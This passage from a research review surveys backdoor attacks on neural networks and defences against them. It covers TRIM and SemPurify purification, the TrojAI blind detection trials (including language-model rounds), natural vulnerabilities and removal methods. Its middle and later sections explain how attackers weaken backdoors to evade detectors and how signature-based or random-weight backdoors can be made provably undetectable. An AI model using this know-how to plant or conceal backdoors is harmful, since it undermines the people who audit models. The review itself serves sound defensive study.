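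The other method, from *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), alters the whole picture without looking for a trigger. It records what a separate image-tagging model recognises in the picture, blurs the picture, and then has an image generator restore the detail, guided by the tags and the tagging model's features. The blur should destroy the trigger, and the guidance should ensure that a picture of a church, for example, still looks like one.

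Neither paper tests STRIP, so the STRIP results in the table come from Le and colleagues. The figures for the other two methods are attack success rates after cleaning; all were at least 97% before it. A dash means the paper gives no result for that attack.

| Dataset and trigger | STRIP, AUROC | TRIM, attack success left (%) | SemPurify, attack success left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.64 | 3.30 | 0.90 |
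| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.74 | 6.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, warping (WaNet) | 0.46 | – | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 0.99 | 16.34 | – |
| Road signs, patch | 0.95 | 3.14 | 0.39 |
| Road signs, blended | 0.92 | 6.45 | 0.15 |
| Road signs, warping (WaNet) | 0.46 | – | 5.68 |

SemPurify's clearest advance over STRIP is on warping, where STRIP did no better than chance. TRIM was weakest on input-aware triggers, the one attack on CIFAR-10 that STRIP detected almost perfectly. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that patterns made for a single picture are harder to isolate and less likely to match a region that TRIM has stored.

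STRIP scored 0.64 for an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, far below what Gao and colleagues found on the same dataset, so its performance depends heavily on the network, the trigger and the blending. The purification results vary as much. Both 2026 papers tested ShrinkPad, an older method that shrinks and pads the picture, against a CIFAR-10 patch attack designed to withstand physical changes. The attack succeeded 91% of the time in one paper and 10% in the other, so small differences between the TRIM and SemPurify columns mean little.

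The evidence that TRIM handles large triggers is also weaker than its paper's title suggests. The main tests used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, and the test of larger ones used 7 by 7, which is less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. The average attack success rate in that test was 1.07% after cleaning. But TRIM would skip a solid trigger if the segmentation model treated it as one region covering more than a quarter of the image. It can also miss two triggers in one image if either is enough to produce the target label, because erasing only one leaves the label unchanged. In the one test with two triggers, though, the attack succeeded only 3.45% of the time after cleaning.

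Cleaning lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. SemPurify lowered clean accuracy from 98.1% to 81.6% on the road-sign network with the warping backdoor, and TRIM lowered it from 96.1% to 89.1% on the network with the blended trigger. When STRIP wrongly rejects a clean sign, the user at least knows that something needs checking, but the user gets no warning when the network misreads a sign after cleaning.

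Both methods are also much slower than STRIP. SemPurify took half a second per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. TRIM's high-quality version spent about seven seconds per picture filling in regions, although faster components can replace the slowest parts. The seven-second figure is hard to reconcile with the TRIM paper's other figures of 5.9 seconds per reconstruction and about 50 regions per picture, unless TRIM skips nearly all the regions.

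## TrojAI: detectors tested on models they had not seen

The researchers who developed the early detectors mostly tested them on backdoors they had planted themselves. They knew the trigger and the target label, and could adjust a detector until it worked. Backdoors planted by someone else are a harder test. Neural Cleanse, for example, did far worse on the MNIST networks that Karra and colleagues generated than on the networks its own developers had made.

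TrojAI tested detectors in blind trials. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and began it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the work to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

The programme assumed that a customer receives a finished model and can't see how it was trained. Several research teams built detectors, while a separate group led by NIST built the models to test them on. Over the programme, this group made 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors.

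For each detection round, NIST released a training set of models and said which ones had backdoors. It kept a test set on its own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on machines with no internet connection. The scores went on a public leaderboard. Researchers outside the programme could also enter.

Teams could submit about twice a day, so a team might have gradually learned about the test set by keeping changes that raised its score. NIST held back a third set of models in most rounds to check for this.

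Teams had not seen the individual test models, but they knew what kind of backdoor to expect. In the early image rounds, they had about 1,000 labelled example models from the same generator that produced the test models. A real customer would not have a comparable set. NIST later released fewer examples, and in some rounds only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

### Polygons, filters and conditions

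For the early image rounds, the testers pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and trained networks to classify the signs. The trigger was either a coloured polygon, on the sign or in the background, or a photo filter that changed the colours of the whole picture.

Many triggers worked only under certain conditions. A polygon might affect only one class of sign, or work only in a particular position or colour. To train this behaviour, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels. One network could contain up to four triggers. The standard Neural Cleanse search is poorly suited to such backdoors.

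The testers also trained the models to resist adversarial examples, so that detectors would be less likely to mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted trigger. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

In the early rounds, each network started from different random weights. Later image rounds mostly started from public pre-trained networks, and this difference mattered a great deal for some detectors. The September 2022 round used two convolutional architectures, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer.

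### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gave each model a probability p of containing a backdoor. The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which averages −ln p for each model with a backdoor and −ln(1 − p) for each model without one. A detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of being poisoned, the loss is 2.3, and at 0.99 it is 4.6. Teams soon learned to keep their predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at distinguishing clean models from poisoned ones.

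The programme later made the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) its main measure. As the detection threshold changes, the ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models detected against the share of clean models wrongly flagged. The area under it shows how often a detector ranks a backdoored model above a clean one. Jindal and colleagues used the same measure for CLIP-Inspector.

A detector that gives every backdoored model a backdoor probability of 0.60 and every clean model 0.55 has a perfect AUC of 1, but its cross-entropy is about 0.65, barely better than guessing. A customer with a single model therefore can't tell from a high AUC where to set the threshold.

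### Results of the image rounds

The table shows the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in their chapters on trigger inversion and weight analysis, along with the same detector's cross-entropy. The weight analysis chapter has no scores for the first four rounds.

| Round | Public models | Hidden models | Inversion: AUC | Inversion: cross-entropy | Weights: AUC | Weights: cross-entropy |
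|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.91 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 288 | 0.91 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Classification, December 2020 | 1,008 | 576 | 0.92 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 576 | 0.93 | 0.34 | – | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 288 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Classification, September 2022 | 288 | 432 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
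| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 365 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach. Its best detectors met the cross-entropy target in each of the first four rounds. Even so, an AUC of 0.91 means the detector rates the clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one in about one of every eleven pairs.

Success also depended on the version of the method. In the three rounds from August 2020 to February 2021, inversion detectors from Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.71. One had a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must have assigned very high probabilities to many wrong answers.

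Purdue University's K-Arm cut scanning time by between 62% and 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse by switching between classes during the search instead of finishing each one in turn. It favours classes whose candidate trigger is small or shrinking quickly, but sometimes picks others at random. In one network, the real target's trigger was still larger than many others after several rounds of searching, so a method that dropped classes whose triggers were slow to shrink could have missed it.

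Researchers at SRI, another institution in the programme, searched each model for several different candidate patterns, favouring those that formed a single connected patch. They then trained a classifier on the public models to decide whether the candidates looked planted. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models, so this detector also relied heavily on examples that a customer wouldn't have.

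Object detectors have far more combinations of class and position to search than image classifiers do. In August 2022 teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few minutes by concentrating on the most promising classes and boxes. It also searched only for polygonal triggers, which suited TrojAI but meant it could miss other kinds.

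### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor without running any images through the model. A typical detector calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. A classifier then learns from the public models which values suggest a backdoor. One such detector checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes, but it took 34 hours in the February 2023 object-detection round, where it calculated many more features.

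The detector that scored 0.99 in September 2022 was even simpler. Its designers subtracted a reference model's weights from each suspect model's weights and rescaled the differences. They selected the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then the 1,000 most informative weights within those blocks. They then fitted a logistic regression, which classifies a model by a weighted sum of the rescaled differences for the selected weights.

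This was well above the best listed inversion score for that round, probably because the models had started from public pre-trained networks. Fine-tuning changes such weights only slightly, so subtracting a reference model's weights leaves mainly the changes from later training. The same method scored 0.96 on the August 2022 object detectors, which shared one dataset and had two architectures. It scored 0.52, close to guessing, on the February 2023 detectors, which had various datasets and three architectures.

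Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to different positions. To handle this, the designers sorted the weights in each block by size.

In a separate 2022 competition, sorting the weights of networks trained from random weights raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on MNIST and from 0.71 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10. But sorting discards each weight's position, and that information is useful when the models start from the same weights. On the ResNets from September 2022, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

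Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes. The detector also has more features to learn from, so it needs more example models. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this trend because the architectures differed too. Unlike inversion, weight analysis doesn't produce a trigger that the user can inspect.

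### Detectors tuned to one round

The testers ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on one another's data to see how well they worked on unfamiliar models. All three rounds involved traffic signs, but many detectors did well only on the round they were built for. Several December detectors from the team that included Purdue also worked on the August models, but none of them worked well on the February models. The team's later detectors did better across rounds.

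Testing on the hidden models also revealed overfitting within a round. Three entries from this team in early February did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to beat the round's target. The testers found no sign that teams had used repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set, because scores on the third set were not markedly worse.

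Performance also varied with the type of model and trigger. In September 2022, the better detectors were correct on about 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the rest. Their accuracy on backdoored networks was more than 20% lower when none of the triggers was a filter. Searches designed to find patches have difficulty with filters, but teams had found other ways to detect them.

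Such patterns are not stable enough to be general rules. Less accurate models were harder to judge in February 2021, but the reverse was true in September 2022. For the February round, Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on whether a larger or smaller share of poisoned training images made detection harder. They analysed roughly 300 models, out of about 900 million possible combinations of settings.

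Combining detectors improved the results. On the held-back models from December 2020, a classifier that used the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148. A combination of just five of those detectors did almost as well, at 0.149. When combinations were limited to one team's detectors, cross-entropy was at least 0.08 higher on average, which suggests that the teams' methods made different mistakes.

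Moving a method from images to text or another kind of data took much more work, because teams had to redesign the detector even though the general idea often carried over. For example, inversion can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but it can't gradually change one word into another.

### Alarms without an attacker

A detector can also flag a model that nobody has attacked. For example, a classifier of aerial photographs might learn that a playing field usually means a school. Someone could then hide a military base from it by building a football pitch there. Such learned weaknesses are often called natural trojans, though the TrojAI testers came to prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because the word "trojan" implies intent.

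The testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. They found 7 among 50 clean models in June 2020 and 11 among 144 in December 2020, but only 1 among 108 in September 2022. In February 2021, the wrongly flagged models tended to have received stronger training against adversarial examples. This training was meant to reduce confusion but may have caused some of it, although the testers did not establish a cause.

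The testers then computed patches to make the September 2022 models misclassify signs in pictures 256 pixels wide. Some patches were squares in the background, 16, 32 or 48 pixels wide. Others covered 5–15%, 35–50% or 50–75% of the sign, and the smallest of these were closest to TrojAI's own polygon triggers. They made five attempts per model with each type of patch.

Large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored models because they effectively replaced the sign. The smallest background squares typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. The pattern also mattered, since small patches of random noise, or pictures of an unfamiliar sign, almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time.

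On backdoored models, some of the small sign patches succeeded more than 80% of the time, and many of these activated the planted backdoor. When the original sign belonged to a class that a planted trigger affected, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. For signs from other classes, 18% produced a label that one of the triggers was planted to produce.

After the testers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models. They conclude that none of the remaining small sign patches worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. (The printed sentence applies this limit to patches that did overlap, but that would contradict the rest of the analysis.) So natural weaknesses probably had little effect on the scores in this round.

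Ordinary published models can have much stronger weaknesses. For example, Tao and colleagues found a small patch that made a classifier label nearly all pictures as one ImageNet class. The two results are compatible because that patch was one example from a wide search, whereas the TrojAI testers chose the original class at random and used models trained to resist attacks.

Every model that Tao and colleagues examined had at least one natural backdoor, and existing scanners found at most about a fifth of them. The researchers attribute most of these backdoors to the make-up of the training data. Retraining the models to resist such patterns removed the weaknesses the team studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

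Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the internal features that distinguish two classes. Swapping the activations of these features between images of the two classes also swaps the predicted classes. If a candidate trigger works mainly by changing the same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

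This distinction is essential when deciding whether to accuse a supplier, but it matters less when deciding whether to use the model, because an attacker can exploit either kind.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

Most of the backdoors in these trials worked almost every time, which made them easier to find. The testers also tried weaker backdoors, which worked less often, but only in language models. In a question-answering round, most detectors did nearly as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In a 2024 round with larger language models, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.00, but on 12 other models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the scores varied widely and the worst fell to roughly chance.

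*Low-ASR Backdoors*, from 2026, extends the question to image classifiers. The attacker plants an ordinary backdoor, then trains the network on triggered images with their correct labels and stops before the backdoor is completely removed. Wang and colleagues' unlearning remedy also trains on correctly labelled triggered images, but uses the trigger that the search recovered.

The experiments used digits, CIFAR-10 and German road signs, with triggers that included patches, blended pictures and warping. As the attack's success rate fell, the evidence that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two newer detectors rely on became much weaker, and the detectors classified the weakened models as clean.

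A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, who can privately test pictures on a copy of the model. If each picture independently had a 5% chance of working, 45 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also adjust a triggered picture by following the gradient. In the experiments, this took far fewer steps on a model with a weakened backdoor than on a clean one, so the weakened model was still biased towards the target class.

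### Removing a backdoor

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can try to remove one anyway. The programme scored removal by fidelity, which multiplies the proportional fall in attack success by the share of clean accuracy that remains. If attack success falls from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, only the clean accuracy counts.

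The June 2024 image round had 24 hidden models. The table compares three methods, with the first three columns of results in per cent.

| Method | Attack success left | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24 | 71 | 51 | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20 | 84 | 91 | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7 | 96 | 98 | 0.94 |

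Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity score as 0.94 in their text but 0.97 in their table. The other figures are consistent with 0.94 if half the models were clean and if accuracy and attack success both started close to 100%.

The two more successful methods leave the backdoor in the weights and use a second network to compare the activations for each incoming picture with those for up to 300 reference pictures. This network then either rejects the picture or changes the activations before the classifier outputs a class. SRI trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Correction was less effective when the reference pictures came from a different source.

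Pruning did the most harm to clean models, leaving them with only 51% accuracy, so treating every model as infected risks damaging the clean ones. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because none of the methods guarantees that no backdoor remains.

### A limit that no detector can pass

A high leaderboard score doesn't rule out kinds of backdoor that the testers didn't try. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that there are backdoors no efficient detector can find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their results differ depending on how much of the model the defender can see.

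An attacker can add the backdoor based on digital signatures to any classifier, but the guarantee assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Neural Cleanse and weight analysis use the weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Someone who inspects the network might notice the part that checks signatures, even without being able to forge one. Even a defender who has seen several working triggered inputs can't make a new one.

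They also proved a stronger result, which holds even when the defender has the complete network and its training data. It covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves, and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer to the data. A dishonest trainer does the same but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Detecting the difference would require solving one of the hard problems, but anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

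The stronger proof means that no efficient method can find every possible backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't cover the image classifiers in TrojAI, which have many layers, with filters or attention weights that ordinary training adjusts. It also doesn't show that a backdoor planted with bright pixels and false labels is undetectable.

Kaneko's proof about backdoors installed by poisoned labels requires the defender to have examples that carry the trigger. Neither proof therefore gives a guarantee about an ordinary pixel patch to a customer who has the weights and only clean pictures.

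Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 theorem as evidence that removing backdoors could be a practical alternative to perfect detection, since a user can apply a removal method without first proving that the model has a backdoor. They list removal methods with provable guarantees among the problems for future research.
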